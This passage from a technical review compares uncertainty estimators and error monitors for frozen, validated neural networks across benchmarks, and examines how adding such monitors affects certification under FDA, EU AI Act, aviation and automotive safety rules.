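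The Mahalanobis score separated mildly corrupted images from clean ones better than any other method, but it had been tuned on that same strength of corruption and lost its advantage at the next strength up. It could not rank errors on ordinary images at all. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the plain network's, so a system could sensibly run both with a separate threshold for each.

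#### Ranking that survives corruption

The results under corruption are the most encouraging for anyone with a frozen network. At the highest of the five corruption levels, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, yet the failure AUROC of every method except Mahalanobis stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10, the failure AUROC fell along with the accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's training images are varied enough that the uncertainty scores remain usable even when the predicted labels are unreliable.

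A fixed threshold can accept a larger share of wrong labels as accuracy falls, even if the failure AUROC stays constant. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones on both clean and corrupted images. The failure AUROC could then be the same on both. But the share of accepted labels that are wrong would rise from 5.7% at 78.5% accuracy to 40% at 25% accuracy, because there are far more wrong labels to accept. An operator would need to notice the change in conditions and raise the threshold, or stop using the network.

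The benchmark may understate the value of ensembles. All methods started from pretrained weights, and if the ensemble members shared the same ones, they probably differed less than networks trained from different random weights. D'Amour and colleagues saw this effect in copies of a network fine-tuned from the same weights. However, nearly all the improvement from the transformer ensemble that Lafage and colleagues tested also came from higher accuracy.

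### Molecules, road scenes, X-rays and language models

Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, tested selective prediction on identifying molecules from mass spectra, a much harder task than sorting photographs. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses. The network turns this record into 4,096 probabilities, each for the presence of one chemical substructure, and compares them with up to 256 candidate molecules from a database. The output is right if the best-matching candidate is the true molecule. The 17,556 test spectra came from molecules that differed in structure from every molecule in the training data.

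They compared an ensemble of five networks, 50 runs of dropout, and 50 draws from a last-layer Laplace approximation. The scores below are normalised AURC, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one:

| | Ensemble | Dropout | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spectra with the right top candidate | 13.1% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
| Probability of the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | 0.347 | 0.369 | 0.392 |
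| Disagreement between runs | 0.438 | 0.464 | 0.461 |

The ensemble ranked first in every row. Converting the entropy scores back to ordinary AURC gives about 0.69 for the ensemble and 0.72 for Laplace, and roughly half of that gap comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy. Within each method, the entropy of the average beat the probability of the top candidate by only 0.02 to 0.03. Disagreement between runs, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, was clearly worse than both. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that a system should reject outputs based on total uncertainty, not its epistemic part.

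Distances in feature space were nearly useless, with 0.977 for Mahalanobis and 0.985 for nearest neighbours. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the features are organised for finding molecules, so their distances need not reflect how hard a molecule is to find. The test design may also matter, because distance from the training data distinguishes little between test molecules if all of them are far away.

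The number of candidates in the database did far better than the distances, with 0.548 for the ensemble, and it requires no access to the network. When Jürgens and colleagues asked only whether the true molecule was among the top 20, the number of candidates reached 0.390 and the probability of the top candidate 0.498. Many applications probably have a similar fact about each case, such as the number of plausible alternatives, that a monitor could use with little extra computation. However, this network was wrong 87% of the time, far more often than a validated network would be, and rare errors may be harder to rank.

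#### Boxes around road users

The results in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) seem to favour an added estimator. The frozen network, CenterPoint, finds vehicles and other objects in laser-scanner point clouds and describes each as a box with nine numbers, including its position, size and speed. Computing the exact Laplace variance requires a separate backward pass through the network for each number, which took 10.6 seconds with about 97 boxes per scene. Zhang and colleagues instead shift the last layers' weights very slightly in ten random directions drawn from the Laplace distribution, rerun the network after each shift, and estimate the variance from the changes in the output. This took 0.54 seconds, about the same as ten runs with dropout.

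They flagged a box as uncertain if its score was above the method's own average, and counted a box as inaccurate if it overlapped too little with the true one. Their method flagged 40% of the inaccurate boxes, the exact Laplace variance 14% and dropout 9%. However, their other figures imply that the methods flagged very different numbers of boxes overall. Their method flagged about 36% of all boxes, so it caught hardly more of the inaccurate ones than random flagging would have. The exact Laplace variance flagged about 30% and did worse than random flagging, while dropout flagged about 6% and did better.

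The new method is also very sensitive to the size of the weight shifts. Shifts of one ten-millionth of a normal draw gave the 40%, and shifts of one thousandth gave 1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that smaller shifts approximate the exact variance better, but their best setting disagrees strongly with the exact variance. If the software uses 32-bit numbers, shifts this small are close to the limit of their precision, so some of the measured variance could be rounding error. The experiment tested one detector on one dataset, without an ensemble, and gives no good reason to prefer Laplace for this task.

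#### Medical images and language models

Little medical evidence includes a true ensemble. In the chest X-ray test by Mahbub and colleagues, five separately trained networks did better than the crop score and dropout, but that test partly measured inflated probabilities instead of wrong labels. The FD-Shifts test on tissue slides used real errors but did not include an ensemble.

Chun and colleagues, whose module rescales the logits of a frozen network, also compared it with ensembles and Laplace. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and the module performed almost equally, with average precisions for correct labels of 98.9% and 99.0% and the same accuracy of 90.7%. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B on reading-comprehension questions, the ensemble was less accurate than a single fine-tuned copy (85.8% against 89.5%) and had a slightly lower average precision (96.7% against 97.1%). The accuracy gap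 of nearly four points suggests that the ensemble's members were poorly trained, possibly because they had only a small dataset to adapt to. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a well-trained ensemble of language models could do.

The Laplace figures in the same comparison can't be right. On the reading questions, the Laplace version answered 88.7% correctly and had an average precision of 65.0%, but at that accuracy, even ranking every wrong answer above every right one would give about 72%. On ImageNet, its reported average precision is 0.13%, while the lowest possible is about 48%. The scores or the evaluation probably contain an error, so these rows are not evidence against Laplace.

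The newer comparisons don't change the earlier findings much. Properly trained ensembles usually led by a small margin, with simple confidence scores close behind. The methods that appeared to win by a large margin were tested under conditions that favoured them.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies define success differently. Daxberger and colleagues rewarded methods for detecting unfamiliar images, while Jaeger and colleagues mostly rewarded them for detecting wrong predictions. The Mahalanobis score ranked first at detecting corruption in ImageNet images but last at detecting wrong predictions on clean images. A monitor for a validated network more often needs to detect wrong predictions, because most inputs in normal use resemble the training data.

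Accuracy is the next cause. Evidential networks look excellent on failure AUROC but ordinary on measures that include accuracy, while ensembles gain mainly on measures that include it. An estimator added to a frozen network can't provide that part of an ensemble's gain because the network's accuracy is fixed.

Tuning can also make a method rank first, as it did for the Mahalanobis score on corrupted ImageNet images. The point at which training stops can matter too. Lafage and colleagues show that, for a road-scene network, the best weights by one validation measure are not the best by another, so a team that saves the most accurate weights may report worse uncertainty scores than the method could have achieved.

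Results also conflict because some tests use small networks and small images. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated all their tests on CIFAR-10, and on nine of thirteen tasks the ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. Researchers still test many new methods first on CIFAR-10. For example, *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compares ten established methods with a new classifier that learns a typical point for each class. Its best reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.4%, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues' single Wide ResNet reached 96.0%. A network that is wrong 14% of the time makes many errors that a stronger network would avoid, and a score that detects those errors may not detect the rarer ones that a stronger network still makes.

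The baseline is often weak as well. None of the three large comparisons lists normalised logits among its methods. On one of Cattelan and Silva's ImageNet networks, normalising the logits raised the failure AUROC by about seven times 0.014, the spread that covers most of the methods in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark. An engineer with such a network could easily credit Laplace or an ensemble with an improvement that a tuned logit score would also have produced.

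### Which method finds which failures

The table combines these comparisons with the results for the individual methods. Each entry is relative to the MSP of an ordinary network.

| Method | Errors on familiar data | Errors on corrupted data or data from new sources | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned logit score | Much better on some networks, equal on others | Gains last under mild corruption | Limited by what the last layer discards |
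| Last-layer Laplace | Equal ranking, better calibration | About equal ranking, better calibration | About equal |
| Mahalanobis distance | Worse | Worse | Better on some datasets, much worse on wildlife |
| ConfidNet | Better on tissue slides, worse on wildlife | Better on tissue slides, worse on wildlife | About equal |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Often slightly better | Anything from slightly better to far worse | Mixed |
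| Deep ensemble | Fewer errors, about equal ranking | Better calibration, about equal ranking | Better, by about two points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
| Evidential training | Better ranking, more errors | Ranking steady on ImageNet | Little evidence |

No added estimator improves on the MSP in every column. A tuned logit score is probably enough for a frozen classifier whose main risk is ordinary mistakes. A classifier that may encounter inputs from new classes could add a distance score with its own threshold. An ensemble is most useful when the network is weak enough for the extra accuracy to matter, but users get that accuracy only if the ensemble's labels replace the validated ones.

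### An experiment with one set of errors

A direct test for a frozen network would fix its labels first and then ask every method to score them. It would run as follows:

1. Choose several validated networks, including an accurate transformer, a network trained with label smoothing and a two-class medical classifier. Record each network's labels on all test data and never change them.
2. Fit every added estimator on the same training and held-out data. Include the tuned logit scores, Laplace, a distance, a correctness head and runs on altered inputs.
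3. Train a deep ensemble and a single-pass model such as SNGP from scratch, and use them only as monitors. Their score for an input is the probability that they give to the frozen network's label.
4. Tune everything on familiar data, with no examples of the shifts in the test.
5. Test separately on familiar data, on data from a new hospital or camera, and on new classes, always against the frozen network's real errors.

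Failure AUROC is a fair measure once the labels are fixed, because every method then has the same errors to detect. An operator would also want to know the coverage, or share of outputs accepted, at a tolerable error rate. Jürgens and colleagues find it with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The procedure uses a set of labelled cases to compute an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted outputs at each possible threshold, adjusting for the number of thresholds it tries. It then keeps the threshold that accepts the most outputs while the bound stays below the target. They allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true rate exceeds the target. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, so results on shifted data would have to include the actual error rate at that threshold.

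The experiment would need roughly 700 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.014 in failure AUROC, assuming the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 and AUROCs near 0.9. A network that is 98% accurate makes that many errors in about 35,000 test cases. A few thousand test cases, which is more than many medical studies have, could reveal only large differences.

A separate comparison should also run the ensemble as a full replacement, using its own labels. This would distinguish the value of better warnings from the value of fewer mistakes, which existing studies mix together. On current evidence, the ensemble would probably be a somewhat better monitor than any single added estimator, because it uses features the frozen network lacks and makes partly different errors. Five additional networks are hard to justify if they improve failure AUROC by only a point or so over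 a tuned logit score. Running a retrained model alongside the validated one would be worthwhile if it catches many of the confident errors that every score from the frozen network misses.

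## Does adding an estimator reopen certification?

An engineer can attach a distance score, a tuned logit score or a second model to a validated network without changing its outputs. The network's test results still hold, but the product now contains an untested component that determines which wrong labels reach a user without a warning. Because regulators approve whole products, the manufacturer may need new evidence for the product, or even a new approval.

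Suppose a company sells the skin-lesion network to hospitals and adds a Mahalanobis score that flags unusual photographs. The accuracy on the 100 outside photographs is still 96%, but the company has no evidence of how often the flag catches a wrong label or what clinicians would do with a flagged photograph. The amount of that evidence a regulator must see before the update ships depends on the industry.

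### Medical devices in the United States

The manufacturer of a cleared device generally needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. This test concerns how the device behaves in use, so a new clearance may be needed even if the network's weights stay the same. Adding a confidence score that only the manufacturer's engineers see would probably not require one. Adding a flag that moves scans up or down a radiologist's queue might, because a false alarm can delay an urgent case.

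Manufacturers can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed modifications without applying again. The guidance is final, but its recommendations are not legally binding. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

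The plan covers only the estimators it lists, so a manufacturer who expects to add one later would benefit from including it in the original plan, with the share of errors it must catch and its maximum false-alarm rate.

### The EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Adding an estimator that the provider planned in the first assessment is therefore not a substantial modification. Adding an unplanned one is substantial only if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

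It is unclear whether a change that improves compliance with the EU AI Act also "affects" it. A warning flag could make the human oversight that the Act requires easier and still count as affecting compliance on a literal reading. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still developing them, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the think tank CERRE.

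The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classified as high-risk by their use and 2 August 2028 for systems subject to product regulation. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on sale when the rules start to apply stay outside them unless their design later changes significantly. An estimator added in 2029 could therefore bring an older product under these rules.

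The estimator may itself be a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI-based safety components of products among the high-risk uses. The European Union's 2026 regulation amending the Act ties that term to the provider's stated intention. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks, for instance to health. A company declares such an intention if it sells an error predictor as protection for patients, but not if it uses the predictor only to choose which images to label next.

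Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. An estimator's scores can contribute to this data, but they cannot show how many errors the estimator missed.

### Aircraft

DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, requires a developer who modifies approved software to analyse the impact of the change and verify the affected parts again. It grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A safety monitor must have the grade that matches the worst failure of the function it monitors, and no single fault may disable both the monitor and the function. The function itself can then sometimes have a lower grade.

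That exchange would make monitors attractive for neural networks, but regulators have not yet agreed to it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the approaches of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA will at first exclude machine learning from software graded A or B. It also does not lower a network's grade merely because the network is part of a larger system, and it is still exploring runtime monitors as a way to comply. An error predictor that is itself a trained network would fall under the same exclusion. A threshold on a computed distance has a better chance of counting as conventional software, although the distance's means and covariance also come from training data.

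Even an estimator that only reads the network's features can complicate certification. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that any change to the hardware or software that runs the network requires an impact analysis, and that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. Compilers for neural networks often merge neighbouring layers into one operation. Exposing the features as an extra output can prevent such a merge and change how the computer rounds intermediate results. A few borderline labels could then flip even though the weights are identical.

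EASA's rules for AI are still drafts. In November 2025 the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers must train new versions offline and introduce them through controlled and documented changes. Organisations must also define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The comment period ended in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

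EASA's June 2026 concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, is also a draft. It was open for comment until 12 August and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities to ask how an applicant will detect and manage declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An estimator could be part of the answer, but neither draft is binding.

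The FAA works case by case, and its first approvals will cover only networks that stay fixed after deployment, as a frozen network does. The FAA has also told industry that it expects requirements and evidence for several properties of each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these include the expected error and a level of confidence, meaning a statistical assessment of how good the output is. An estimator could supply that assessment for each output, but the applicant would then have to show that the estimator is right.

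### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, requires an impact analysis for every change to a safety-related system. It also requires freedom from interference, which means software with a lower safety grade must not disturb higher-grade software through shared memory, delays or corrupted messages. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, extended this work to AI components in December 2024. It calls for an explicit argument that the component is safe enough and for further checks after release.

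ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding safety requirement between two redundant elements, each held to a lower grade, if the elements are sufficiently independent. A network and a separate radar might qualify, but a network and a monitor that reads the network's features probably would not, because inputs that those features represent poorly can cause both to fail.

### What the product does with the score

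Adding the same estimator can be a trivial change in one product and a major one in another, depending on who relies on its score. The scale below is an inference from the regulations' tests of safety, purpose and compliance; the regulations don't contain it.

| Use of the score | New risk | Evidence the manufacturer probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers study it before release, and it is not in the product | None in use | None beyond the network's own |
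| The product logs it, but no user sees it | Interference with the network | Proof that outputs and timing are the same |
| The user sees it beside the label | Too much or too little trust in the label | The above, plus a study of how users react |
| A low score triggers a review or a fallback | False alarms, delays, a poor fallback | The above, plus the monitor's error rates and tests of the fallback |
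| Outputs with a high score skip a review that everyone used to get | Silent failures that a person would have caught | Probably a new assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

The option in the first row is useful. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers must identify the situations in which a model's confidence drops and show that these limits create no unacceptable risk. A developer can use an estimator to find those situations, then ship the product without the estimator.

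In the last row, an estimator saves the most money and does the most damage if it fails. EASA uses similar reasoning for the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification (formal approval for its purpose) if someone independently verifies all its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, EASA wants qualification in proportion to the risk.

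### The monitor's numbers

Let *e* be the network's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{silent failures} = e\,(1-s), \qquad \text{flagged} = e\,s + (1-e)\,f$$

Take a network that is wrong on 1% of cases, with a monitor that catches 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 cases the result is:

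| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Silent failures fall from 1% to 0.2% of cases, and the monitor flags about 5.8% of all cases. Only 80 of the 575 flags, about one in seven, point to a real error, so a clinician who reviews them may start to approve flagged labels without checking.

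A catch rate of 80% at 5% false alarms is also hard to achieve. If the scores of right and wrong outputs are Gaussian with the same spread, it requires a failure AUROC of 0.96. At an AUROC of 0.87, roughly the level of the ImageNet networks in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, a monitor with 5% false alarms would catch only about 48% of the errors, and silent failures would fall to 0.52%.

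Making the monitor more sensitive quickly increases false alarms. Suppose the network is wrong in 1% of cases, and a lower flagging threshold raises the catch rate from 80% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. In 10,000 cases, the monitor then catches 10 more errors and raises 1,485 more false alarms.

All of these rates are estimates. If the monitor caught 80 of 100 observed errors, the 95% margin on the catch rate is

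$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, and the rate of silent failures anywhere from 0.12% to 0.28%. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,540 errors, which this network makes in 154,000 labelled cases. If the requirement is a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, catching 80 of 100 is not enough. The monitor has to catch 87.

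At an error rate of 0.1%, it takes about 100,000 labelled cases to collect even 100 errors. Engineers can run the monitor on every error the network made on its old test set if they kept the inputs and correct labels, and if they did not use those errors to design the monitor or choose its threshold.

### What an assurance argument must show

An assurance argument gives the reasons a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. For a monitor on a validated network, it must establish at least six things.

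The monitor must not influence the network. Engineers can run it on a separate processor or in protected memory, then run the whole original test set on the new build and compare every output with the old build's. The certification argument also has to cover monitor crashes. If the software treats a missing score as "no alarm", every network error after a crash goes unreported, so a missing score should raise an alarm.

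The warning must arrive in time. ISO 26262 uses the term fault-tolerant time interval for the time between a fault and the hazard it could cause if nothing intervened. Suppose this interval is 300 milliseconds, the monitor takes 100 to compute its score, and the switch to the fallback takes 150, which leaves 50 to spare. If another program on the same computer can delay the monitor by 80 milliseconds, the switch could finish 30 milliseconds too late. The safety argument must therefore use the monitor's longest possible running time, including such delays, rather than the average.

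The developer has to justify the threshold by the consequences of silent failures and false alarms. For example, if the hazard analysis sets a limit of 0.3% silent failures, the engineers can look for the threshold that meets this limit with the fewest false alarms.

The monitor has to keep working when conditions change, or the operator has to notice that it doesn't. Suppose the network moves to a new hospital where its error rate is 5%, and the monitor still flags 5% of correct predictions but catches only 20% of errors. It flags 1% + 4.75% = 5.75% of all cases, the same share as before, but silent failures have risen from 0.2% to 4%. An operator who tracks only the number of alarms would not notice the change.

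The remedy is for people to check a random sample of the outputs the monitor accepted. In the new hospital, about 4.2% of the accepted outputs are wrong, so a sample of 100 would have about a 99% chance of containing at least one error. At the old hospital, the chance would be about 20%. Two or more errors in 100 would therefore be a good reason to investigate.

The estimator's failures must be sufficiently independent of the network's. Suppose a supplier advertises an estimator that detects 95% of unfamiliar images, with 5% false alarms on familiar ones, and the network has a 1% error rate. If all the network's errors are on unfamiliar images, the estimator misses 5% of them, so the rate of silent failures (errors that raise no alarm) is 0.05%. If only 20 of every 100 errors are on unfamiliar images, the estimator catches 19 of those and, by chance, about 4 of the 80 on familiar images,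 so the rate is 0.77%. Measuring the catch rate on the network's own errors avoids this underestimate.

The same caution applies to a second monitor. Two monitors that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. If both use the same collapsed features, they could miss the same 20%.

Finally, the fallback has to be safe. If it is wrong on a share *r* of the flagged cases, the total error rate of the system is

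$$e\,(1-s) + r\,\big(e\,s + (1-e)\,f\big)$$

With the numbers above, the total error rate is 0.2% plus 5.75% times *r*, the fallback's error rate on flagged cases. A clinician who is wrong on 5% of those cases brings the total to about 0.5%, half the network's own rate. One who is wrong on 20% brings it to 1.35%, worse than having no monitor. The break-even point is 13.9%, the network's own error rate on flagged cases. A fallback that does worse than the network on these cases adds errors, even if it does very well on average. This can easily happen, because some flagged photographs are too ambiguous for anyone.

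The formula counts every error equally, so it does not suit a car whose fallback is to stop. Stopping for 495 false alarms in 10,000 decisions could be more dangerous than the errors it prevents.

### Detection ratings

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a system can fail and deciding which to fix first. In its traditional form, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. A detection rating of 10 means that nothing would detect the failure. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number. A wrong label on a dangerous lesion might have a severity of 9, an occurrence of 5 and a detection rating of 10, which gives a risk priority number of 450. If the team accepts that a monitor lowers the detection rating to 6, the number falls to 270.

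These ratings are only ranks, so a product of 270 does not mean 60% of the original risk. The newer handbook of the American and German car industries, from 2019, replaces the product with a table of priorities. It also separates detection before release from monitoring in the finished car, which teams often confuse. The detection rating in a design FMEA describes how well tests before release would find a fault. A monitor in the finished car belongs in a supplementary analysis, which has its own rating for monitoring and system response. An engineer who lowers the design rating because of a runtime monitor is therefore crediting the monitor in the wrong analysis.

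The credit is also unjustified if the average catch rate hides a low rate for the most serious failure. Suppose that 90 of the network's 100 errors are minor and 10 are missed cancers, and that the monitor catches 78 of the minor errors and 2 of the missed cancers. Its overall catch rate is 80%, but its rate for missed cancers is 20%. An FMEA lists these as separate failures, so the missed cancers should keep a rating near 10. Ten missed cancers are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the monitor had caught 8 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

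A team should also refuse the lower rating if the estimator has results only from out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, or if its warning arrives after the harm or goes to someone who cannot act on it. For comparison, ISO 26262 classes diagnostic coverage of hardware faults as low at 60%, medium at 90% and high at 99%. These classes don't formally apply to neural network errors, but a monitor with a catch rate between 72% and 88% would be in the lowest one.

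### Approved systems with a monitor

Public accounts of AI approvals in aviation include no example of a certified system with a post-hoc uncertainty estimator. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail one approved means of compliance, for a small Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins chose this network because it was low-risk (grade D) and the pilot makes the decision. The evidence consisted of a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. The network had to meet the usual requirements even though it was only a sub-component, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no monitor for its errors.

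Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European applications to be runway-overrun alerting and then traffic detection.

In 2018 the FDA authorised an automated system that can withhold its answer. IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and returns no diagnosis if the image quality is insufficient. This is only a partial precedent for adding an estimator, because the check was part of the product from the beginning. It also assesses only image quality, so it would not flag a sharp photograph that the network misreads. Some of the more than one thousand AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised may well contain an uncertainty estimator, but manufacturers rarely publish their internal designs.

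### Retraining with approval in advance

The case for keeping old weights is weaker if a regulator will approve retraining in advance. Under an FDA change control plan, a manufacturer can replace the weights without a new application if the plan lists the modification and the manufacturer follows the plan's methods. The AI Act is similar, because a change the provider planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) states this explicitly for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A hospital could then get a network that no longer makes last year's errors, whereas an estimator can only flag them.

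Retraining also spares people work. If a new version halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, it does so without any human review, whereas the monitor in the example produced 575 reviews in every 10,000 cases. The monitor does leave fewer silent failures, at 0.2% compared with 0.5%.

Advance approval removes the need for a new application, but the manufacturer still has to collect fresh cases and validate each new version by the methods in the plan. If the plan requires checking only average accuracy, a version could pass despite negative flips, which are cases the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong. These flips make a hazard analysis out of date. A better plan would limit negative flips and include a list of cases that every version must get right.

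Repeated updates weaken the protection further. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is just too bad to release. If ten such versions are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same test cases increases this risk.

The plan would also have to cover refitting the estimator, choosing a new threshold and testing both after every update. The tests would rely on the new network's errors, which are fewer if the update succeeded.

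The benefit of freezing a network therefore depends on the industry. A US medical device company with plenty of fresh labelled data and a good plan has little regulatory reason to keep an inferior network. In aviation, Halldale's account of the EASA draft describes controlled and documented changes but no advance approval of future weights, so freezing the network is more useful there.

A manufacturer can also combine the two by freezing the network and monitoring it between planned updates. Once a clinician has labelled the flagged cases, they are useful training data for the next version. They should not be the only new data, because they include none of the errors the monitor missed. The best source of those errors is the random sample of accepted outputs that the operator needs anyway to check the monitor.
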